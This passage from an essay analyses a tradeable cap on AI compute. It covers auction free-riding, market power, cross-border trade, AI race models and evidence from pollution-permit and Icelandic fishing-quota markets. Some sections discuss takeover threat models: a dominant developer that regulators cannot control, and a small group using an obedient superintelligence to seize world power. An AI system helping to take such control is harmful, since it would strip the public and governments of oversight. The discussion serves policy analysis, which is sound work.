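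If the two established developers decide independently and at random whether to outbid the newcomer, each does so with a probability of 4/7 (assuming that a coin toss settles ties). The chance that neither bids and the newcomer gets the block is then 18 percent. With five established developers, the chance rises to about 32 percent, even though they would together lose $250 million. Das Varma and De Stefano (2022) describe blocking entry as a public good among incumbents, because each benefits no matter who pays. A monopolist cannot free-ride, because there is no other incumbent to pay. They also find that a merger between two incumbents reduces free-riding, so mergers among frontier developers could make foreclosure more likely.

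A company may even gain by publicly staying out of the bidding. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, describe a takeover fight over Perrier, the French mineral water company. The food group BSN was bidding against Italy's Agnelli family. It feared Nestlé less as a competitor than the Agnellis, so it proposed that Nestlé take control and withdrew, letting Nestlé win.

A frontier developer could do the same with compute. If its presence in an auction would frighten another developer into bidding very high, it might prefer to stay out and let a cloud company or a smaller laboratory win. It would have to commit to staying out, for instance by missing the registration deadline, because the others would still bid against it if they thought it might return.

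The rivals could try to agree on who pays whom. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that such agreements are usually unstable because some group can do better by breaking them. For a sale to be stable, the item must be worth at least twice as much to the buyer as the total harm the sale does to the other buyers. The price must be high enough that the other buyers can't profitably pay the seller not to sell, and the buyer's gain after paying that price must be large enough that they can't profitably pay the buyer not to buy. In the table above, a sale to the leader does $45 million of harm, so the block would have to be worth at least $90 million to the leader, but it is worth only $30 million.

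### A large buyer can hold the price down

Although rivalry can raise bids, a buyer large enough to affect the price also has a reason to buy less, because each extra allowance it buys raises the price of all the others it buys. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes the first model of this effect, which Robert Hahn published in 1984. The model has one large company and many small ones that take the price as given.

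In the earlier example, a frontier developer and a recommendation business each started with 20 allowances. Now suppose that many small businesses together have the recommendation company's costs. If the developer buys x allowances, the price is 100 + 10x dollars, and one more is worth 300 − 30x dollars to it. But buying one more also raises the price of the x it was already buying, so its true extra cost is 100 + 20x. It stops when

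100 + 20x = 300 − 30x

which gives x = 4. The developer buys four allowances at $140 instead of five at $150. Its own gain rises from $375 to $400, while the sellers' gain falls from $125 to $80.

The starting allotment matters again here, unlike in a market where nobody can move the price.

| Allowances the developer receives | Allowances it ends up with | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $100 |
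| 20 | 24 | $140 |
| 25 | 25 | $150 |
| 40 | 28 | $180 |

The developer ends up with the competitive amount only if it receives exactly 25. If it gets more, it becomes a seller and holds some back to keep the price up. A regulator who wanted to limit a dominant developer could therefore give it few or no free allowances, and the developer's own bargaining would keep it smaller than it would be in a competitive market.

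Buying less to keep the price down might not work for long if companies can save allowances for later years. Hahn and Stavins cite a finding by Matti Liski and Montero that large buyers then lose their power over the price. A buyer can't convince sellers that it will stop at four allowances when it will clearly want a fifth next month.

A buyer that competes with the sellers for customers may prefer a high price for allowances. In Misiolek and Elder's *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (1989), a dominant company buys more permits or sells fewer than it otherwise would, to raise its rivals' costs. According to Hahn and Stavins, the rivals then have to use more expensive ways of cutting pollution. Under a compute cap, rival developers would have to use less compute or pay more for it.

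The two motives can offset each other. If the small businesses in the example also competed with the developer, each allowance it bought from them might be worth an extra $50 because of the business it would win from them. Adding 50 to the right-hand side of the equation gives x = 5, the same number as in a competitive market. If the extra value is $100, the developer buys six and ends up with 26 allowances. Whether a powerful buyer concentrates compute more than an ordinary one therefore depends on how much business it could win from the sellers. A developer might win a lot from a smaller AI laboratory but would win nothing from shops that rank shoes.

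### Governments that will not sell to a rival

Under an international cap, governments might hold the allowances themselves. Montero expects countries to matter more than companies in a global carbon market, even where companies do the trading. A government can raise the permit price by putting a tariff on permit exports, or lower it by subsidising cleaner technology so that its companies need fewer permits. Governments may also link their national markets only loosely, each deciding how much trade to allow.

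A government could use the same tools to keep compute from a rival. Jehiel and colleagues mention that a sale may harm the seller, whose payoff is then the price minus the harm. They don't pursue the point, and applying it to compute is an inference. It implies that a government will ask a rival for at least the compute's value at home plus the harm it expects from the rival's use of it.

Suppose a unit of compute is worth $60 to a Chinese company and $100 to an American one. If neither side feared the other, the Chinese company would sell at a price in between. But if the Chinese government expects $70 of harm from the American company's use of the unit, the asking price rises to $130 and the sale doesn't happen.

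Fear can also raise the bid. If the American government expected $50 of harm from Chinese use of the same unit and added this to its company's bid, the bid would be $150 and the sale could go ahead. When both governments fear each other equally and are willing to pay, their fears cancel out and compute goes to whoever values it more in use. Fear blocks a sale across the border only if the seller's side fears more than the buyer's, by an amount greater than the compute's extra value to the buyer. This seems likely in practice, because a government can forbid an export without spending much but would have to find money to support a purchase. It might also refuse to put any price on national security.

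If trade did stop at the borders between blocs, it could continue within each of them. Suppose that two blocs receive 60 units each. One has developers with weights of 10 and 3 for how much they value lower loss, and the other has developers with weights of 5 and 1. With k at 0.05, as in the three-developer example, trade leads to these results:

| Developer | Units with worldwide trade | Units with trade only inside each bloc |
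|---|---|---|
| First bloc, weight 10 | 62 | 46 |
| First bloc, weight 3 | 20 | 14 |
| Second bloc, weight 5 | 32 | 49 |
| Second bloc, weight 1 | 7 | 11 |

The closed border keeps the world's highest bidder from getting more than half of all the compute, but it does little for competition within each bloc, where one developer still has more than three-quarters of the units. The two largest developers together hold about 78 or 79 percent of all units whether the border is open or closed. When it is closed, they are nearly equal in size and on opposite sides of it.

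xAI's rental of compute to Anthropic suggests that companies may be more willing than governments to sell to a rival. If xAI thought it would lose customers as a result, it could have charged a high enough rent to cover that commercial loss.

Countries outside both blocs would be in a position much like Ukraine's. Each bloc would pay for these countries' allowances partly to keep them from the other bloc, and might also pay the countries not to sell at all. States have made similar deals over weapons. Jehiel and colleagues mention that China agreed not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries in return for the United States lifting an embargo on satellite exports to China. If several allies wanted to keep a neutral country's allowances from the other bloc, each would have a reason to wait for another to pay. The largest ally would probably pay most of the cost, since it has the most to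 lose.

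## When the traders' gain undoes the purpose of the cap

A government that won't sell compute to a rival is including the harm it expects to suffer in its price. The market price leaves out harm to everybody else. In the three-developer example, trade turned an even split of 90 units into holdings of 63, 20 and 7, and the developers together gained about 0.19 in the model's units of weighted loss (an allowance costs 0.0065 in the same units). To judge the trade, a regulator would have to compare that gain with any change in the risk to the public.

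If the risk depends only on total compute, as it does on total emissions for carbon dioxide, trade leaves the risk unchanged and the 0.19 is a clear gain. If the risk depends on how developers divide the compute, trade could raise or lower it. Researchers disagree about which case describes AI.

### Four ways to count the harm

| What harm depends on | Before trade | After trade | Change in harm |
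|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 90 | 90 | None |
| Largest holding | 30 | 63 | Roughly doubles |
| Sum of squared holdings | 2,700 | 4,418 | Rises by 64% |
| Number of projects above 25 units | 3 | 1 | Falls by two-thirds |

Total compute is the right measure for a cap meant to save electricity. The largest holding matters most to someone who expects the first dangerous system to come from whoever has the most compute. If harm is measured by squared holdings, a developer that doubles its compute does four times the harm. Competition authorities measure industry concentration in the same way, by adding up squared market shares. Counting projects above 25 units makes sense if any developer of that size could cause a disaster and further compute adds little danger.

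The leader ends up with 33 more units, and the traders gain about 0.0058 for each one. If harm depends on the largest holding, trade is a net loss when each of those units does more than about 0.0058 of harm, or about 90 percent of the price of an allowance. If harm depends on squared holdings instead, trade becomes a net loss when adding one unit to a 30-unit holding does about 0.0067 of harm, slightly more than the price.

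Even when trade passes this test, the developers will trade too much. The last unit the leader buys is worth barely more to the leader than to the seller, so that sale adds almost nothing to the traders' gain but does as much harm as any other. If each unit added to the largest holding does 0.003 of harm, free trade is better than a ban, with a gain of 0.19 against added harm of 0.10. But the net benefit would be about 14 percent higher if the leader stopped at 53 units.

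### How small a risk would cancel the gain

The traders' gain looks small compared with the expected loss under almost any estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose an allowance for one chip-hour costs $1.50, and trade moves eight billion chip-hours a year to the leader, about half of what the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply in a year. If the gain on each chip-hour is 90 percent of the allowance price, the traders gain about $11 billion a year. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's output, an added risk of one in 9,000 per year would cancel that gain.

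Estimates of the total risk are far higher than that. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses two figures for the chance of catastrophe if developers race at full speed to AI that surpasses human scientists. The main figure is 75 percent, from the AI Futures Project, and the lower one is 25 percent. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has measured any of these risks, but a change of one in 9,000 would be tiny compared with all of these estimates.

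By the same arithmetic, if concentrating compute instead lowered the annual chance of a catastrophe by one in 9,000, the public would gain as much as the traders. So whether trade raises or lowers the risk matters far more than how much the traders earn.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes making developers pay for the risk they add. They would share compute and data through a broker, which would charge a fee just high enough to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress. Setting the fee would require an estimate of that risk, and someone who thinks that pooling compute makes the world safer would want to pay the developers instead of charging them.

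### The case against a dominant developer

The simplest objection to concentration is that the leader would get to dangerous systems sooner. Gan assumes that a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. Take a stretch of research that would last 18 months for each of the three developers under the even split. If they start level, spend the same share of compute on research and keep their holdings fixed, trade changes the times as follows:

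| Developer | Units after trade | Months without trade | Months with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 63 | 18 | 12.4 |
| Middle | 20 | 18 | 22.0 |
| Smallest | 7 | 18 | 37.3 |

Trade lets the first developer finish five and a half months earlier, so the public has that much less time to prepare. It also gives that developer a head start of almost ten months, though all three started in equal positions.

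A leader that far ahead might be hard to control. Bornstein and Bedi ask whether a government or anyone else could stop or regulate a company once it had developed artificial general intelligence, and what would happen if the company's goals diverged from the public's. An inspector can order changes at a company that needs its licence and could lose customers to competitors, but it is less clear what the inspector could do if the company had the only system of its kind and the government depended on it.

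According to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, even if companies succeed in making superintelligent AI that obeys them, a tiny group of people, or one person, could control "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months. The AI would offer them various options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Better safety research wouldn't remove this danger, because the danger comes from an AI that does what its owners want.

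This is why Plan A calls for dozens of companies at the frontier, though having several developers protects the public only while they remain rivals. An AI Futures Project author, answering a critic of the plan, argued that corporations and governments would find it harder to abuse their power over AI if more companies in more countries had frontier systems. Another commenter doubted this, because the few who held the power could agree to shut out everybody else.

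### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument for having fewer developers. It models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. If μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does.

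Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The two effects balance when

s·e/μ = 1/n

which gives

s = μ/(e·n)

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams rises. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

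| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race. This effect dominates when skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

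Trade wouldn't necessarily change the number of teams, since all three developers in the example still have some compute afterwards. But it would change how far ahead the leader is. When every team knows all the capabilities, the top team's safety is

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. The second team could still win by taking more risk than the leader. If the leader is far enough ahead, though, the second team would need to take so much risk that it prefers to lose. The leader can then afford to be careful.

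If two equally capable teams are in front, Δ is zero and neither takes any precautions. So for developers that differ only in compute, an even split is the most dangerous division in this version of the model, and trade that gives one of them a lead makes everyone safer. The levelling effect that would reassure the AI Futures Project causes the danger here.

However, the model cannot represent the AI Futures Project's other fear, that the winner would use its AI to seize power. The model ends once someone builds a working AI, and it treats that as a full success for whoever built it. The outcome would still count as safe if the winner then used the AI to seize power.

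### Later models of the race

A compute cap fixes the total compute that developers can share. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't consider a fixed total, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. That supports letting a small developer sell all its allowances and leave the race.

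Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then give them more resources, so that they have room for both safety and capability. When there are many firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous. This finding is about the number of firms sharing the pool, but trade that leaves three competitors with 63, 20 and 7 units changes their sizes, which may not have the same effect as removing one.

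Gan puts numbers on the effect of having more laboratories. A laboratory in this model accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the hazard by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle:

hurdle = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. κ is how strongly a head start improves the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The hurdle rises with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm its speed could do, and because it has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's figures, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

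| Laboratories | Share of compute spent on capabilities research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three, all limited to 10% | 10% | 28 | 52% |
| Three, at the pace best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan assumed the 75 percent figure for three laboratories and fitted the model to it, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. A 10 percent limit on research that binds all three laboratories lowers the risk about as much as removing one of them. A government worried about racing could therefore limit research instead of encouraging developers to merge, and still have three competitors.

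Gan's laboratories each keep their own compute, so a race between two of them uses a third less compute than a race between three. Trade under a cap would instead transfer the departing laboratory's compute to the remaining ones, so the figures probably overstate what trade could achieve by removing a competitor.

In the same model, the number of laboratories stops mattering if they all publish their capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research brings the danger closer for all of them equally, so they all slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Plan A combines dozens of companies with public research, and Gan's result suggests that making the research public makes having so many companies much safer. But real companies would publish late and withhold some findings. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same findings.

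*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, since much safety work also improves the product. It also finds that leading companies neglect catastrophic risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Fewer competitors might therefore mean less reliable chatbots but a lower risk of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability and coordination can also change how competition affects safety.

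### Whether a leader would slow down

A head start makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful. In the 18-month example, the leader could pause for five and a half months, finish no earlier than it would have without trade, and still be four months ahead of the middle developer. If it doesn't pause, trade only shortens the time the world has before the leader finishes.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the present race to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own. Trading allowances would give the leader a longer lead, but there would still be reason to doubt that it would choose to slow down.

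*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when a leader would choose to wait. Two firms each decide at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only when the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. The leader may pause, and even let its rival draw level, if safety research is close behind. If safety research is far behind, the leader races to keep its lead, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and the danger would continue during the wait.

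What firms do also depends on the hazard, and there are two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research relative to the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Below the first cutoff, the firms can only race. Above the second, a firm no longer gains by racing at all times, even if its rival does. Between the two, the firms may race or hold each other to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

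In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, and both firms would be better off at a safe pace. But if the leader waits and its rival never slows down, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to make it race.

This model gives both firms the same top speed, but after trade the followers would have less compute and couldn't catch up as fast, so the leader could wait longer without losing its lead. This favours concentration, at least if the leader fears disaster and knows that safety research is only slightly behind.

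*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that, in its model, developers race however terrible a catastrophe would be. A catastrophe harms every developer equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares deploying now with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can reduce the danger by stopping, because the danger comes from the world's most advanced system. A leader with a long lead is closer to the second model than a developer whose rival is about to deploy anyway.

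Researchers also disagree about whether developers should know how far along their rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, disaster is least likely when nobody knows. Fudenberg and Koh find that developers find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their progress. The difference is that teams in the first model choose their safety level once, whereas firms in the second can see a rival speed up and respond. A compute market that runs for years is more like the second model, so a public register of who holds which allowances would probably help developers keep to a safe pace.

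### Experiments with people in the lead

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. In the experiment, 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback that would cost the player everything if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

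The results didn't support the main hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

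A longer lead doesn't seem to have restrained players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The estimated effect was a slight increase in their chance of choosing Unsafe again. This matters for AI because the leading developers are already racing. Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, unlike the danger that a cap addresses.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same kind of race in groups of two to five. More players didn't consistently lead to more Unsafe choices, and the pattern varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of who was ahead, so the results are weak evidence of what real companies would do.

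### Three aims for a cap

A regulator might cap compute to slow frontier AI development, limit the number of dangerous projects, or prevent any one developer from dominating.

If developers keep their findings secret, the frontier advances as fast as the leader does. A cap of 90 units with trade gives the leader 63. The regulator would have to issue 189 allowances to give it that many through an even split without trade. Trade therefore makes the cap less than half as strict as it looks for the developer the government most wants to slow down.

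If every developer published its findings immediately, the pace would depend on their total research. Trade would then leave the pace unchanged as long as buyers and sellers spent the same share of their compute on research. A regulator could also limit research directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under such a rule, the leader could buy more compute but couldn't use its newest model to design the next one.

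For the number of dangerous projects, everything depends on how much compute a dangerous project needs:

| Units needed for a dangerous project | Developers with enough before trade | Developers with enough after trade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |

If a project needs 25 units, trade leaves one project instead of three, which could be a large benefit. If three projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares several powers taking such chances at once to "global Russian roulette". Inspectors would also have one company to watch closely instead of three, although it might spread its 63 units over many data centres.

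If a dangerous project needs 40 units of compute, splitting the allowances evenly prevents any such project, while trade makes one possible. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed over time, so the effect of trade could change even if the cap stayed the same. A regulator might initially ban trade because no developer had the 40 units it needed, then find a few years later, when 25 were enough, that the ban was sustaining three dangerous projects.

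Trade harms the third aim most. It raises the leader's share of compute from a third to 70 percent, and a tighter cap doesn't reduce that share. Limiting how much one buyer may hold would reduce it directly. But a limit of 30 units would also restore the even split, leaving three projects above 25 units and no developer far enough ahead to wait for safety research.

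## What happened to ownership in pollution, fishing and spectrum markets

In the three-developer example, one developer ended up with 70 percent of the cap no matter who held the allowances at the start. That result combines the independence property with a second claim, that trade concentrates allowances. The independence property can hold without concentration, since trade might spread permits among many small buyers. Governments have run markets in pollution permits, fishing quotas and radio licences for decades, and these markets provide evidence on both claims.

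### Eight pollution markets

Hahn and Stavins rated how well the evidence from eight markets supported the independence property:

| Market | What might have interfered | Support for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol, United States, 1982–87 | Trading costs | Medium |
| CFCs (chemicals that destroy ozone), United States, from 1988 | Two dominant producers | Medium |
| Sulphur dioxide, United States, from 1995 | Trading costs, state regulation, uncertainty | Low at first, later high |
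| RECLAIM, Los Angeles area, from 1994 | Trading costs, uncertainty | High |
| Nitrogen oxides, north-eastern United States, from 1999 | Large traders, uncertainty, cautious managers | High |
| Carbon dioxide, European Union, from 2005 | Possibly uncertainty | High |
| Trade between states under the Kyoto Protocol | Trading costs, large traders, governments' other aims | Low |
| Carbon dioxide from power plants, north-eastern United States, from 2009 | Possibly uncertainty | Unknown |

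Statistical tests back only the ratings for RECLAIM and the European carbon market. The others are judgements about how much the obstacles mattered. In the north-eastern nitrogen oxide market, for example, some managers told an interviewer that they had held back from trading for fear of moving the price. Hahn and Stavins still rated support as high because the market seemed to work reasonably well overall.

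In the lead market, refineries that used less lead than the law allowed earned credits, which they could sell before the regulator had verified them. Some credits were invalid, so buyers had to spend time and money checking on sellers. This checking made the programme 10 to 20 percent less cost-effective, and a fifth of the refineries in one sample never traded. Compute allowances could have the same problem if a company could sell a surplus based on its own log of chip use before an auditor had checked the log.

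In the sulphur dioxide market, it took a few years for companies' final holdings of allowances to become independent of their initial allotments. At first, some power companies tried to stay within their allotments instead of trading. By one estimate, the industry spent $280 million more than necessary in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996. But the number of allowances traded nearly doubled each year at the start, and brokers' commissions averaged less than 2 percent by 1996.

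A similar delay would matter more under a compute cap. Larsen and Dean hope to gain about a year from their research limit, so an even split of allowances that lasted two or three years could keep developers' compute equal through much of the period that worries them. But AI developers already buy and rent compute through very large contracts, so they would probably learn to trade allowances faster than the power companies did.

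The sulphur market was also fairly concentrated. Its four largest companies received 43 percent of the allowances, yet researchers found no sign that they manipulated the market. The five large frontier developers would start with a similar share, roughly 40 to 50 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most American power companies in the 1990s sold electricity in separate territories and so had little to gain by keeping allowances from one another.

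Of the eight markets, the Kyoto Protocol's most resembles an international compute cap, because it let countries trade parts of their national emission targets. Its low rating is based on a forecast rather than measured results. Hahn and Stavins pointed to governments' other aims and their power over the price, and also noted that a sovereign state could fail to comply. Under a compute treaty, that would threaten the cap itself.

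### RECLAIM's random calendars

It is hard to test whether a plant's permit allotment influences its emissions, because regulators usually give more permits to plants that pollute more. Plants with many permits would then have high emissions even if the permits had no effect. The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) made the effect easier to test because one part of each plant's allotment depended on chance.

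The market began in 1994 with 392 facilities, most of them in manufacturing. Each received a schedule of free permits, generally with fewer permits each year. A permit covered one pound of nitrogen oxides, and its holder could not save it for later years. To avoid a scramble for permits at the end of every year, the regulator randomly assigned each facility to a calendar on which its allotment fell either each January or each July. Between January and June, a facility on the July calendar therefore had about 13 percent more permits than it would have had on the January calendar.

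If permits influenced emissions, the July group should have polluted more in those months. Fowlie and Perloff (2008) used this difference in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* to separate the effect of the permits from the effects of all other differences between the facilities. The table gives the estimated change in a facility's emissions when its permits rise by 10 percent, with the approximate 95 percent range in brackets.

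| Method | Adjusting for prices and wages | Adjusting for each quarter's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +4.0% (1.5 to 6.5) | +4.6% (2.1 to 7.1) |
| Using the random calendars | −0.8% (−7.9 to 6.3) | −4.2% (−9.7 to 1.3) |

In the simple comparison, permits appear to have a strong effect on emissions. With the random calendars, the effect can't be distinguished from zero. The results probably differ because the regulator gave more permits to plants where cutting pollution would be expensive, and those plants kept polluting. From 2001 to 2003, when every facility's allotment shrank at the same rate, even the simple comparison showed no significant link between permits and emissions.

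In an earlier study of the same market, *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions*, Fowlie and Perloff (2004) had concluded the opposite, that allotments did affect emissions, especially at firms with high trading costs. The final version of their 2008 paper, Fowlie and Perloff (2013), kept the same title. It covered 376 firms and put the July group's advantage at 15 percent, according to J-PAL's summary, *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*. It again found no detectable difference in emissions, but it could not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

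The random calendars also produced only short-term differences. Operators of plants on the January calendar knew that the other group's permits would fall six months later, so they had no reason to rebuild their equipment differently. The study doesn't show whether operators who expected fewer permits for ten years would have invested differently. This question matters more for compute, because developers plan data centres years ahead. RECLAIM is better evidence about what developers would do with chips they already have than about how they would invest.

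In 2013, power companies in most EU countries lost most of their free carbon allowances, while those in eight countries were allowed to keep a significant share. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) compared the two groups using data from 2009 to 2017. The companies that lost free allowances bought more allowances and emitted about as much as before. This held for large emitters and for the power sector as a whole, but small emitters showed signs of responding to their allotments. Zaklan suggests that trading may have cost small companies too much, or that they lacked the resources to make good trading decisions.

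Power companies that lost free allowances could usually afford to buy replacements, and a frontier developer with tens of billions of dollars to spend probably could too. A small laboratory might be more like Europe's small emitters, or might run out of money. The evidence therefore suggests that withholding free allowances from the leading developer would do little to restrain it, while giving them to a small laboratory might affect how much compute it used.

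### How trading costs keep permits in place

A firm won't sell spare permits if finding a buyer and arranging the sale costs more than the permits would earn. In the European carbon market, 30 percent of firms did not trade to meet their obligations between 2008 and 2012, according to *Emissions trading with transaction costs*. These firms produced only 10 percent of the emissions the market covered, and most were small or had more permits than they needed. The study could explain much of this behaviour by assuming that trading cost a firm about €10,000 a year plus €1 per permit.

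Suppose a firm gains €5 on each permit it sells, before paying a charge of €1 per permit and a fixed cost of €10,000 a year. The charge leaves €4 per permit, so the firm must sell 2,500 permits a year to cover the fixed cost. A firm with 2,000 spare permits keeps them, while one with 20,000 sells them and makes a €70,000 profit. Trading costs of this kind discourage small holders from selling but hardly affect large ones.

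Sellers may be more reluctant to trade than buyers. Abrell et al. (2021) found that European companies short of allowances were more likely to trade, and traded more, than companies with a surplus. A company that is short must buy allowances or cut its emissions to comply with the law, but a company with a surplus doesn't have to sell. If small laboratories also held on to surplus compute allowances, some would go unused, and total compute would be below the cap.

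Some costs of taking part in a market don't discourage trade. Jaraitė, Convery and Di Maria (2010), in *Transaction costs for firms in the EU ETS*, found that small Irish firms paid an average of €2.02 per tonne of carbon dioxide, more than 18 percent of the allowance price, while the largest paid 5 cents. Most of this was administrative cost, which a firm has to pay whether or not it trades. It may drive a small firm out of business, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to keep spare allowances rather than sell them.

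Trading became fairly cheap in RECLAIM. Early on, brokers charged $150 per trade plus 3.5 percent of its value, and trading costs reduced trade by about a third, according to one estimate. In a later survey, brokers' fees were between 1 and 3 percent. By 2003, only 12 percent of facilities had never traded.

Costs like these would prevent few sales of compute. A university department with allowances to run ten chips for a year would have 87,600 chip-hours. If it gained only 50 cents an hour by selling them, its total gain would be about $44,000, several times the fixed cost estimated for Europe. Trading costs alone might stop someone with one or two chips from selling, but not a laboratory with a thousand.

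### Iceland's fishing quotas

The pollution studies mostly measure emissions and costs, so they provide little evidence on whether trade concentrates permits. Ownership is better documented in fishing. Under a system of individual transferable quotas, a government sets the total catch for each species and gives boat owners shares of it, usually in proportion to their past catches. An owner with 1 percent of the cod quota may catch 1 percent of that year's total or sell the share.

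Iceland introduced a quota system in 1984 and extended transferable quotas to all species in 1991, when the ten largest companies held 24 percent of all quota, measured by its value in cod. The ten largest now hold 57.7 percent and the twenty largest hold 76.8 percent, according to *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*, a study by the food research institute Matís. Government of Iceland figures show that the number of vessel operators with quota fell from 1,174 in 1993 to 928 in 2003. Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million* counts 377 companies with quota in the 2025–26 season, though it may define a holder differently.

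Matís attributes much of this to technology. Modern boats and processing plants are much more efficient, but only large companies can afford them. Falling catches also forced many small companies to sell their shares to larger ones. A 0.1 percent share of the cod quota allowed a boat owner to catch 254 tons in 1987 but only 106 tons in 1994, according to *Icelandic fisheries*. Several villages lost most of their quota when the owners sold out or moved away.

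In the basic three-developer model, a tighter cap shrinks every developer in the same proportion. Iceland's experience was closer to the version of the model in which small amounts of compute are useless. Owners have to pay for a boat however little it catches, and a laboratory has to pay its researchers even if it can't train a useful model. If a compute cap became stricter every year, small laboratories might have to sell their allowances just when the leader most wanted to buy them.

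The Icelandic government limited each company to 12 percent of the main quota, with a lower limit of 5 percent for the coastal fleet. In January 2023 the largest company, Brim, was just under the main limit with 11.34 percent, according to the Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023). Samherji was second with 7.27 percent and Síldarvinnslan third with 6.87 percent. Samherji also owned about 30 percent of Síldarvinnslan. Together they held more than 14 percent, but the law combines companies' quotas only if one owns at least half of the other.

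A draft bill in 2025 would have lowered that threshold to 20 percent, but it met a lot of criticism and has gone no further. The AI industry has similar ties, since cloud companies own stakes in the developers that rent their chips. Counting each company's allowances separately would miss these ties.

Iceland's quotas are still widely spread compared with AI compute. OpenAI alone used between 11 and 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of its fleet. That share was already close to or above Iceland's limit before any trade in allowances. The change in Iceland also took more than 30 years, but compute can move much faster because a company can rent a rival's data centre without buying the building or hiring its staff.

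### Surplus boats and market power

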